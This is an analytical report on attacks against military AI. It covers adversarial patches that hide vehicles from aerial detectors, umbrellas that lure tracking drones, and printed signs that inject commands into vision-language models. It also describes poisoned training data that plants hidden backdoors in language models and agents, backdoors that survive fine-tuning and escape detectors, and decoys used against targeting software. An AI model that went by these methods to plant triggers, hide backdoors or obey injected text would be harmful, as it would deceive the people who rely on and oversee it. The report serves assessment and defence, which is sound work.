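Isolated detections may be less useful than the 3.3-second figure implies. An isolated detection can also be a false alarm, so an operator might set the software to ignore anything that does not appear in at least three of ten consecutive frames. If the detector sees the vehicle in 1 per cent of frames at random, any given set of ten has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of meeting that threshold.

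Persistence can also hurt the attacker. When the pattern fails, it may fail for ten seconds at a stretch, which gives the tracking software 300 good frames. A 99 per cent success rate is generous for a printed pattern. At 70 per cent, errors that last ten seconds hide the vehicle for only about half a minute.

Neither 3.3 seconds nor 17 minutes is therefore a safe estimate. The right figure depends on how long errors last in real footage, which the study does not report.

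### Printed patches seen from the air

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) got patches to work from greater heights than RAND did. They laid printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars, then filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector.

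From the balcony, the roof patches cut the detector's confidence that a car was present to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. From the drone, confidence fell to 21, 51 and 75 per cent of normal for the three cars. At 21 per cent, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.19, well below the team's detection threshold of 0.5. At 75 per cent, it would score about 0.67, and the detector would still report it.

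Preparation may explain part of the difference from RAND's findings. Du and colleagues designed their patches using hundreds of pictures of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights. An army that knows where the enemy's drones will fly could prepare patches in a similar way for a fixed site, but not for a convoy.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) adds no new field evidence. It reports eleven outdoor measurements, but they match those from 2021, and the results table cites the earlier paper. The new experiments are digital. In them, strips placed around a car worked best, although roof patches had generally done better outdoors. Adding simulated rain, snow and fog to the design process made the patches less effective at lowering the detector's confidence, even in pictures with the same weather.

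In the digital experiments, a random pattern on the roof also greatly reduced detection. The detector's mean average precision was 56 per cent on untouched pictures, 20 per cent with a random roof patch and 6 per cent with an optimised one of the same size. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, but the random roof patch caused a drop of about 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised one. The outdoor tests included no random patches, so they don't show how much of the effect came from covering the roof.

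Shrestha and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the failures that an ordinary design of the same size caused. After that subtraction, the optimised patches raised the failure rate of any of four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points in a simulated city. They raised it by as much as 60 points for one model that labels every pixel, even though they were not designed against that model.

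They also put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match. The decals failed in all 21 trials, but that is too few to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate the simulation had predicted. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 13.3 per cent. If it were 12.1 per cent, a set of 21 trials would still produce no successes about one time in 15.

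### An umbrella that draws drones in

Many consumer drones can follow a person. The software draws a box around the person in each video frame, and the drone moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone reacts as if the person had moved away, and it flies in to about half its former distance.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to shrink the box that a drone's tracking model draws around its target. When they had full knowledge of the model, their best patterns brought the drone to within half a metre every time. However, the drone was not flying in these tests. An experimenter carried it forward by hand until the box returned to its original size.

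The flights with commercial drones are better evidence. The team had no access to the drones' software and flew each of three models ten times. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never within half a metre. Of the two lighter drones, which follow from only about 2 metres, one came within half a metre in six of its ten flights and the other in eight.

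Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looked rather like a standing person. The others serve as a rough control, and their failure suggests that an open umbrella alone was not enough. It also shows that transfer is unreliable, since an attacker who could make only one umbrella might well have made one that didn't work.

FlyTrap matters for the 3.3-second argument because the error had to last: one bad frame would not make a drone fly several metres towards someone. Xie and colleagues also tested software that looks for suspicious changes in the box over time. The software raised an alarm on 61 per cent of attacks with the basic pattern, but on only 3 per cent when they designed the pattern to evade it.

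Despite these success rates, the military use is limited. Drawing a surveillance drone into range of a net or a shotgun would be valuable. But an attack drone is already trying to reach its target, so the target would need a pattern that breaks the drone's lock or moves it elsewhere.

### Signs that a model obeys

Vision-language models can read, which gives an attacker another way to manipulate them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) carried out prompt injection through a camera by putting written commands on signs in front of models that were making decisions for drones and cars. The attackers could not see inside the models, but they could send them test pictures and knew the operator's instructions.

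The researchers tested the signs on GPT-4o, a commercial model, and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open one. On pictures not used to design the signs, GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in 71 per cent of cases when choosing a roof for an emergency landing, 82 per cent when driving and 91 per cent when looking for a particular car. InternVL did so in 52, 51 and 67 per cent. InternVL also made the same mistakes fairly often with no sign present, including 33 per cent of the time when driving, so the signs caused only some of its failures.

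Burbano and colleagues then placed printed signs in front of a small robotic ground vehicle with a camera. They report a success rate of at least 87 per cent. A sign's colours could also affect the outcome. In one driving test, the model ignored a sign that said "Proceed" but obeyed the same word in different colours.

The car search is the most worrying of these tasks for an army. The drone was meant to find a missing police car, and the attack made the model identify an ordinary car as the missing one. This is a false positive, a type of error that RAND's study did not cover.

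There are good reasons not to apply these rates directly to weapons. Both models are several generations old, many military detectors do not read text, and a soldier watching the video could also read the sign. But newer, more capable models may not be safer. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over better to new pictures on GPT-4o because it was better at reading.

### Attacks through a hacked network

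Printing, distance and light no longer matter if the attacker can change the image after the camera has taken it. Zhang and colleagues excluded this case because it requires a cyberattack first, and they pointed out that an intruder could then do more destructive things. In their digital tests, however, the patches that failed above 100 feet in the desert had cut detection almost to zero when the team inserted them directly into the images.

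That case matters if the National Academies were right that the most likely attacks on military AI come through cyber access. An intruder would still need a reason to alter pixels rather than carry out simpler sabotage, such as deleting a target from a list, and the best reason is stealth. Deleting an entry may leave a trace in a log, while a slightly altered image looks normal to an analyst and keeps misleading the detector. An intruder could also copy the detector and leave, which would allow the people designing printed patterns to mount a white-box attack.

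### A field test that could settle the question

A useful test would fly the detectors an armed force actually uses, at its usual operating heights and distances, over several sites and in different light. It would compare four versions of the same vehicle: bare, covered with an ordinary camouflage net, carrying a random pattern, and carrying an optimised pattern of the same size. Comparing the two patterns would show what the optimisation adds, and comparing the optimised pattern with the net would show whether an enemy has any reason to use the pattern instead.

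Separate teams would design the patterns, each with a different amount of knowledge. One might have only public information, another might have a captured drone, and a third might have the complete model. Each team would have to commit to its patterns before seeing the test sites, and the organisers would record what the work cost.

The organisers should count passes over separate vehicles, because thousands of frames of one parked truck are close to a single observation. If an attack failed in all of 59 independent passes, they could be 95 per cent confident that it works less than about 5 per cent of the time. They should also record continuous video and measure how long the tracking software takes to confirm each vehicle, to replace the 3.3-second estimate. Running the same passes with and without radar would show how much sensor fusion helps. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could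 run a test like this through SABER, its programme for attacking battlefield AI under realistic conditions.

Lohn's warning would look much stronger if the team with only public information could hide vehicles for whole passes and the net could not. If the patterns worked only for the team with the complete model, the danger would depend mainly on whether models stayed secret. If the net did as well as the best pattern at a fraction of the cost, the sceptics would be right about hiding vehicles. The test would not measure false alarms, though, unless some of the patterns were designed to cause them.

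## Can poisoned training data reach a military model and stay hidden?

An enemy who uses data poisoning tampers with the training data before the model exists. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models with as few as 250 documents, and some backdoors have survived all later training without showing up in ordinary tests. These experiments used fairly small models that the researchers trained themselves. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole attack, from a page or picture that an enemy controls to a wrong answer from a military system. A Dutch team did poison detectors of military vehicles, but the damage was easy to see.

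### How a backdoor forms

A white square in the corner of a picture is enough to trigger a simple backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the experimenters stamped a square of 3 by 3 pixels on 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a single class.

Suppose that class is "lorry". If *r* is the share of poisoned pictures and *x* + *t* is a picture with the trigger stamped on it, training lowers the combined loss

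(1 − *r*) × average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *r* × average of *L*(*f*(*x* + *t*), lorry).

The model can make both averages small at once. The vehicle's shape predicts the label on clean pictures but gives the wrong answer on poisoned ones, which always contain the square and are always labelled "lorry". Training therefore strengthens a rule that the square outweighs everything else. Clean pictures don't weaken this rule because they never contain the square.

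Ordinary tests miss the backdoor for the same reason. Testers measure accuracy on pictures they held back from training, and if none of them contains the square, the model never applies the rule. To reveal the backdoor, testers would have to stamp the trigger on the test pictures and measure the share that the model puts in the attacker's class, which is called the attack success rate. Defenders can't do this because, unlike the attacker, they don't know what the trigger looks like.

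An attacker who uses false labels risks discovery, because someone who checks the data may notice a tank marked as a lorry. Hershkovitz describes a method that is harder to notice, called clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the picture slightly and keeps the correct label. An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger by corrupting only the examples of one small group. A model trained to detect online radicalisation might then mark one minority's posts as high-risk but work normally for most people, so its average accuracy would hardly change.

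### The routes into a military model

Public web text is the best-studied route. Automated crawlers collect this text to train language models, and anyone can add to it. Hershkovitz cites research showing that an attacker who edits Wikipedia just before its periodic snapshots could poison 6 to 7 per cent of a snapshot's tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Volunteers may soon correct the live page, but the snapshot keeps the poisoned version. The Russian-linked Pravda network has already placed manipulated content in Wikipedia, a likely source of training data, but this does not show that such actors have planted a backdoor or affected a military model.

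False documents that a working model merely looks up become poison only if developers later train a model on them.

Attackers can also poison open datasets, for example by buying an expired web address that a dataset still lists and putting different pictures there. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that military developers are adopting the civilian habit of starting from open datasets and ready-trained models, because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives a similar reason: good labelled data is scarce, and a force that expects a capable enemy may need outside data to get enough of it.

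Attackers can also upload a corrupted open model under a name almost identical to a trusted model's, and developers may download it by mistake. Hershkovitz gives the example of PoisonGPT, a civilian language model that behaved deceptively while appearing normal.

The evidence on labelling contractors is less direct. A dishonest labeller could mark some training pictures wrongly. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25 to 35 per cent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that 3 to 5 per cent of labellers acting together could change a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the study did not test sabotage, and careless workers make scattered mistakes rather than coordinated ones. An army can restrict the work to vetted staff, but an insider could still add false examples or edit the model's parameters directly.

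An enemy can most directly influence data gathered on the battlefield. Liezenga and colleagues imagine an enemy fixing patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to film. The enemy would not control the labels. If it painted one symbol on all its supply lorries, the other side would correctly label them as lorries, and a model trained on the footage might learn to associate the symbol with lorries. The model might then mistake a launcher with the same symbol for a lorry. The effect could be weak, because a model that already recognises lorries by their shape gains little from learning the symbol. Liezenga and colleagues did not test this form of poisoning.

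| Route | Evidence so far | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Outsiders have placed manipulated text in likely sources, and poisoned text has created backdoors in test models | That planted text has reached a model in military use |
| Open datasets | Researchers have shown how to replace listed content; TNO poisoned a small set of military pictures | That the poison would pass an armed force's own checks |
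| Reused open models | A tampered civilian model appeared normal | That a military developer has adopted one |
| Labelling contractors | Many online workers give unreliable answers | That organised labellers could sabotage a military dataset unnoticed |
| Insiders | People with access can alter data and models | How often anyone has done so |
| Battlefield data | The enemy partly controls what sensors record | That staged scenes can create a usable backdoor |

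### Why 250 documents can be enough

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

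Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.007 per cent of the smallest corpus and 0.00016 per cent of the largest. The largest corpus was 43 times the size of the smallest, yet the attacker needed no more documents to poison it. Under an older assumption that poison must make up 0.1 per cent of the data, the attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens for the largest corpus, about 600 times as many.

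Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. A rare trigger probably helps too, since clean text that never contains it cannot teach the model a different response to it.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team poisoned the fine-tuning data of an existing model with 8 billion parameters, so that it answered harmful requests when the trigger was present and otherwise refused them. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely set off either backdoor.

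Making a model output gibberish has limited military value. An enemy could put the trigger in a radio message and disable the model that summarises intercepts, perhaps at the start of an attack, but the staff would see the failure immediately. A believable summary that left out an armoured brigade would do more harm. The experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a model write such a summary.

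### A test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues had much less success with images. They collected 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars and used them to fine-tune two common detectors. To poison an image, they added a coloured patch and relabelled the objects as military trucks.

When researchers poisoned 20 per cent of the training images, the attack worked on at most 10 per cent of test images with the patch. When they poisoned 40 per cent, it worked on at most 52 per cent, but the detector's score on clean images, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100. An ordinary test would have caught that drop. The detectors also mistook objects in clean images for military trucks about as often as objects in patched ones, so much of the apparent success came from learning bad labels in general, and the detectors had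 barely learned to respond to the patch itself.

The percentages are high partly because the dataset is tiny. Forty per cent of 1,456 images is fewer than 600, which is not far from the number of documents that Souly and colleagues used. Perhaps 600 images would also be enough in a collection of a million, but an earlier civilian test makes this doubtful. A similar attack in that test poisoned 30 per cent of a far larger collection and succeeded only 48.5 per cent of the time. Results from language models may also not carry over to detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them.

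### Does filtering remove the poison?

Before training a language model, developers extract the text from crawled web pages and discard pages that are repetitive, in the wrong language or of poor quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much poisoned text would get through if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers replaced the comments in saved copies of web pages with poisoned text and ran those pages through the filters used for an open dataset.

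About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comment sections. The extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data. An attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages for 250 successes. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

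The filters rejected most of the poisoned pages because they reject most pages with comments, whether or not the comments are planted. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments.

The planted comments in this estimate averaged about 38 words, though, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' 250-document result had about 1,680 tokens each. Gibberish is also easier to remove than false claims. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, and in Graf and colleagues' tests this step removed attacks based on gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The gibberish backdoor that needs only 250 documents may therefore be one of the hardest to deliver through comments.

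Graf and colleagues found that poisoned text in online advertisements would not reach the training data, because the crawler's saved copy of a page does not include the text of its advertisements.

### Does later training remove it?

After pretraining, the main training run, developers fine-tune a language model on data they have chosen so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect of their poison. They had taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the chosen company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for an unpoisoned model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the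 effect in larger models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite with a different kind of poison. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used three stages of clean training to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison linked a trigger to a command that fetches and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program even years after training.

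Poison again made up 0.1 per cent of the data. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts that contained the trigger. The figure was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of clean training, so the other two stages did not reduce it. This measure favours the attacker, since an average chance of only about 8 per cent per attempt could produce the same result. But an agent that works all day on an army's files would make many attempts.

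The trigger in this test was a file path containing the name of an AI company. Such paths would occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to insert anything after training. The name of a headquarters or a weapons programme might work the same way on a military network. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts.

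Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

Success with the file path rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent in larger ones. This result probably conflicts with Graf and colleagues' because the two teams planted different things. A general preference for Boeing can affect many ordinary answers, so clean training has many chances to change it. A rule about a particular file path stays unused during clean training, so nothing corrects it. Hu and colleagues also used a great variety of documents, whereas Graf and colleagues drew the poison for each experiment from 40 question-and-answer pairs.

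The style of the documents also mattered. The 92.7 per cent came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. Sample conversations of an agent issuing the command achieved only 3.2 per cent. This makes filtering more difficult, because plain prose is harder to pick out than a strange conversation.

However, a dose of 0.1 per cent is large. It amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. In a single training run, Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string in 2,500 documents, which held about as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' 250. The backdoor then worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Hu and colleagues did not try the file path at that dose.

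Hu and colleagues assumed that the poison would reach the training data, citing earlier research that included Graf and colleagues' study. At the success rate Graf and colleagues reported, an attacker would have to try posting comments on almost 400 million pages to get 500,000 poisoned documents into the training data. A government could publish its own websites instead, but nobody has measured how many of those pages would end up in the training data.

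Training on clean data is therefore an unreliable defence against a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the highest success rate depends on a very large amount of poisoned data. The models on GenAI.mil also have far more than 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect models that large to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small models. Their experiments left out a stage of training on high-quality data that large developers often add.

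### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

An army that receives a model from a supplier may never see its training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme on this problem in 2020. Research teams built detectors that estimated how likely a model was to contain a backdoor, also called a trojan, and evaluators tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

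The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the suspicious behaviour. It takes far more computation but handled larger models better.

The evaluators scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors all scored 1, but every backdoor in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to guessing.

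Weak backdoors did not always escape detection. In an earlier round on question-answering models, they lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Twelve models is also a small sample. Still, a weak backdoor could be useful to an enemy who can show an agent the trigger thousands of times, though less useful to a launcher crew that needs to fool one drone.

Detectors also flagged clean models. Reese and colleagues attribute this to "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass. A model might similarly learn to identify tanks by the mud around them, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut without having planted anything. This makes it hard for investigators to tell sabotage from poor training, though the difference may matter less to a commander, since either flaw is a reason not to use the model.

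Engineers may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues found ways to weaken backdoors, but none that guaranteed a clean model. The programme also did little work on language models with more than 7 billion parameters or on agents, the systems armed forces are now adopting fastest.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and asked whether a defender could recover the trigger. The defender could inspect the model and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model.

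The simplest method was to test a long list of tokens and see which one caused the behaviour most often. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A real defender would have to include it by luck or test the whole vocabulary. Longer triggers make the search much harder. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, while testing every pair would take about 86 billion.

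More sophisticated searches, which used the model's gradients, never recovered the trigger, but they did find other inputs that broke the model's safeguards. 97 per cent of random tokens made one model label harmful requests as safe, so the real trigger was hard to distinguish from other tokens.

Some backdoors left clues. One trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which gives a defender more chances to find it by accident. Some poisoned models' scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to 10 percentage points, although their other abilities barely changed. These clues are reasons to investigate further, but Hughes and colleagues found no method that caught every backdoor.

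Defenders have a better chance of detecting poisoning when they hold the training data. Liezenga and colleagues trained a program to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures, then used it to flag pictures with an area it rebuilt badly. On their military images, the program scored 0.94 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. However, it detects patches that are out of place in a picture, so it might miss a real symbol painted on a real lorry.

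### Dormant backdoors and the public record

The trigger for a dormant backdoor can be something staff enter, as well as something a sensor picks up. One of Hershkovitz's examples is a prompt that they would use only during a particular kind of mission. The resulting failure might look like the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs in models as conditions change, and the attacker could deny responsibility. Hershkovitz worries especially about satellites, because analysts often have no second source to check a model's output from orbit. A poisoned classifier on a satellite could mislead them for months.

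Waiting also carries risks for the attacker. The army may replace the model, change its sensors or retrain it on new data before the war starts. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The attacker cannot easily check that a dormant backdoor still works, because testing it could reveal it.

None of this research documents the poisoning of a military system in the field. Hershkovitz's four main real-world cases are all civilian: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users quickly corrupted in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image dataset; the Pravda network; and a study that corrupted a model for dosing the drug warfarin. The lack of a military case is only weak evidence of safety, because an armed force might not find a backdoor and would probably keep it secret if it did.

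A convincing public case would need the poisoned examples, the trigger and a comparison with the same model retrained without those examples. If the retrained model no longer responded to the trigger, investigators could rule out a natural trojan, a similar flaw that arises without poisoning. They would still have to show that an enemy had planted the examples.

Armed forces could learn a good deal without waiting for such a case. Researchers could publish harmless invented facts on ordinary websites and later ask military language models about them, to measure how often outside text reaches the models. At an exercise, one team could paint a symbol on its lorries while the other films them, labels the footage and retrains its model as usual, to test whether an enemy could poison a model through battlefield footage. Developers could also poison the same number of pictures in small and very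 large military datasets, to find out whether the effect on detectors depends on the number of poisoned pictures or their share of the dataset.

A separate, blind test would be needed to measure whether backdoors stay hidden. Evaluators would receive a mix of clean and poisoned models, including some with weak backdoors, and would have only as long as they get in practice, which for the Pentagon's newest models is less than 30 days from public release. If they missed most of the backdoors, the Pentagon could not rely on replacing its models frequently for protection, because the next model may have learned from the same poisoned pages.

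## Is deceiving a machine different from deceiving a commander?

Deceiving a machine is in many ways like deceiving a commander. A decoy gun or a false radio signal misleads both because it resembles the real thing. But there are differences with machines: an enemy can rehearse against a copy of a model, one false document can mislead everyone who uses a system, and a model may accept evidence that a careful person would reject. Experiments with language models support these concerns. The public evidence about sensors and weapons is much more limited, and in the best-known cases it is hard to tell whether the decoys fooled the software or the people using it.

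### What changes when the audience is a machine

US doctrine defines military deception as deliberately misleading an enemy's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in ways that help the deceiver's mission. Planners deliver the false evidence through "conduits", such as the media, according to *WiP* (2024), a paper that applies the doctrine to computer networks. By that definition, the target in the invented targeting chain is still the officer who approves the strike, and the detector is only a conduit. But unlike a newspaper, which prints a false story more or less as received, the detector turns a picture into a label, and the officer may see only the label.

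The military strategists Bell and Whaley held that one can distort reality for an enemy in two ways, by "showing the false", as with a dummy tank, or by "hiding the true", as with a real tank under a net. Either method works on machines. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), which summarises their theory, adds that psychologists generally define deception as creating false beliefs, and that computer scientists had to widen this definition to cover machines because machines have no beliefs.

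Soldiers fooled machines long before machine learning existed. During the Vietnam War, US forces scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to search the data for North Vietnamese supplies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges the project mildly successful at best and says the enemy on the ground easily spoofed it.

Deceptions are easier to rehearse against a machine than against a commander. A staff that wants to mislead a particular general cannot try a thousand versions of a story on him and keep the one that works, but it can do this with a copy of a target model or a similar model. A trick that works once on a machine may also keep working, whereas a general who has fallen for it will at least be wary of it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that false content in a system's document store can persist across queries and sessions, so a single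 insertion may mislead many users for months.

Decoys are also getting cheaper to produce in large numbers. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) compares dummy tanks and mock airbases with synthetic pictures of HIMARS, a US-made rocket launcher, which could leave an opponent unsure how many launchers exist. Unlike physical decoys, the pictures don't have to be built or transported. However, a picture posted online deceives only an army that collects pictures online, and it doesn't change what that army's own drones record.

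Some machine errors are also strange by human standards. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted false passwords and keys for ARTEX, an AI agent that attacks computer systems. In 55 of 110 valid runs, the value the researchers extracted from ARTEX's results was a planted fake, and in 30 of those 55 ARTEX reported the fake as genuine. In one run, ARTEX recognised an administrator's password as a decoy because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file as real. A human attacker who found the fake password would probably have doubted the key too.

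People can also be poor at detecting deception, though. An older experiment, described in *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016), tested a planning program and a human staff against opponents who attempted nine feints. The program identified four and the staff three, a difference too small to rank them. Both missed most of the feints even though no forces were hidden.

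### China's scheme for defeating enemy AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has published a scheme for counter-AI operations that divides an enemy's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes the scheme using articles in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, and studies by PLA researchers. Most of the methods have obvious precedents.

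| Target | Methods that PLA writers describe | Closest older practice |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Decoys; coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat or engine vibration; junk data and corrupted examples | Camouflage, dummy tanks, false radio traffic |
| Algorithms | Testing how a model decides, then using crafted inputs and unexpected manoeuvres to mislead it | Learning an enemy commander's habits and exploiting them |
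| Computing power | Missile strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and links; floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up processors | Bombing headquarters, jamming radios |

PLA Daily argued that the most reliable approach is to attack all three at once. This makes sense because a system with spare capacity and a working link to a second sensor can easily check a suspicious radar track, but checking is much harder once noise has used up that capacity and a missile has cut the link.

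Chinese officers worried about this weakness before they saw a use for it. In May 2020, a PLA Daily (2020) commentary on the dangers of military AI warned that algorithms built on big data were still fragile when the data were poisoned, and treated this as a hazard for any army that adopted AI. The later scheme exploits the same fragility.

The PLA also expects the enemy to attack the PLA's own machines. PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in a model's training data. Its remedy is to add deception to simulations and run war games in which operators practise spotting bad advice and overruling it. Instructors can then see when officers override a faulty algorithm and whether they can explain why. The training could help, but it could also teach officers to reject good advice, so the PLA would need to count how often they do that as well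 as how often they accept bad advice. Defense One gives no results from the training.

Doctrine and sales catalogues show what an army wants to do, but the army may be able to do much less. Chinese companies advertise inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and camouflage that works against cameras, radar and infrared. Much of this equipment would also fool a human observer, which fits the RAND researchers' view that older methods are often the better choice.

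張's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in the Taiwanese navy's journal, proposes a similar idea, using polluted data and tactical decoys against the PLA's planning software. This software can infer missing information, which would undermine the concealment that Taiwan relies on to preserve its forces. If concealment no longer works, the defender has to mislead the software with false information.

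The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States may covertly make an adversary's AI less reliable and must expect the same in return. The Atlantic Council's *Information Fires* (2026) says that countering an adversary's whole network of sensing, communication and targeting is a critical priority, and that the work should begin before any fighting.

### The trap at Zhurihe

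The PLA's best-known example comes from an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. At night, the Blue Force fired on what looked like the Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. Blue began to move its guns, because artillery that has fired is likely to draw return fire. Exercise control then stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

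The Red commander explained afterwards that he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked out these fakes, and Blue wasted ammunition firing at them. The firing also revealed where Blue's guns were, and Blue lost guns when Red targeted them.

The account is plausible, and its second half does not depend on AI, since a gun reveals its position when it fires, whatever the crew's reason for firing. But the account comes from the winning commander, whose army has an interest in advertising the result. Defense One does not give the date of the exercise, the number of decoys or any detail about what Blue's software did. Blue was also a Chinese force, and it is unknown how closely its targeting system resembled an American one.

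The main limitation of the Zhurihe exercise as evidence is that the PLA did not repeat it with the AI software switched off. If Blue's officers had chosen targets from the same sensor data without AI, they might have fired at the same decoys, perhaps a little later. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that decoys can trap an army that uses AI-assisted targeting, but weak evidence that AI made the trap work better.

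### Decoys and disguises in Ukraine

Defense One says the PLA's work reflects lessons from Ukraine, where sensors cover so much of the battlefield that deception has become more important. Two well-documented cases show how hard it is to tell what an object in the field has fooled.

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that wooden decoys of HIMARS launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones spotted the decoys and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea. If the officials were right, the effect was large, since each missile cost far more than a decoy. But the decoys were built to fool people watching drone video, and the report does not show that a recognition model chose any targets.

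By contrast, the car tyres that Russian crews began laying on the wings of parked bombers in 2023 were probably meant to deceive a machine. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Some missiles steer by comparing sensor images with a stored image, so the tyres could plausibly make one miss. Other observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones, and Russia has not explained them.

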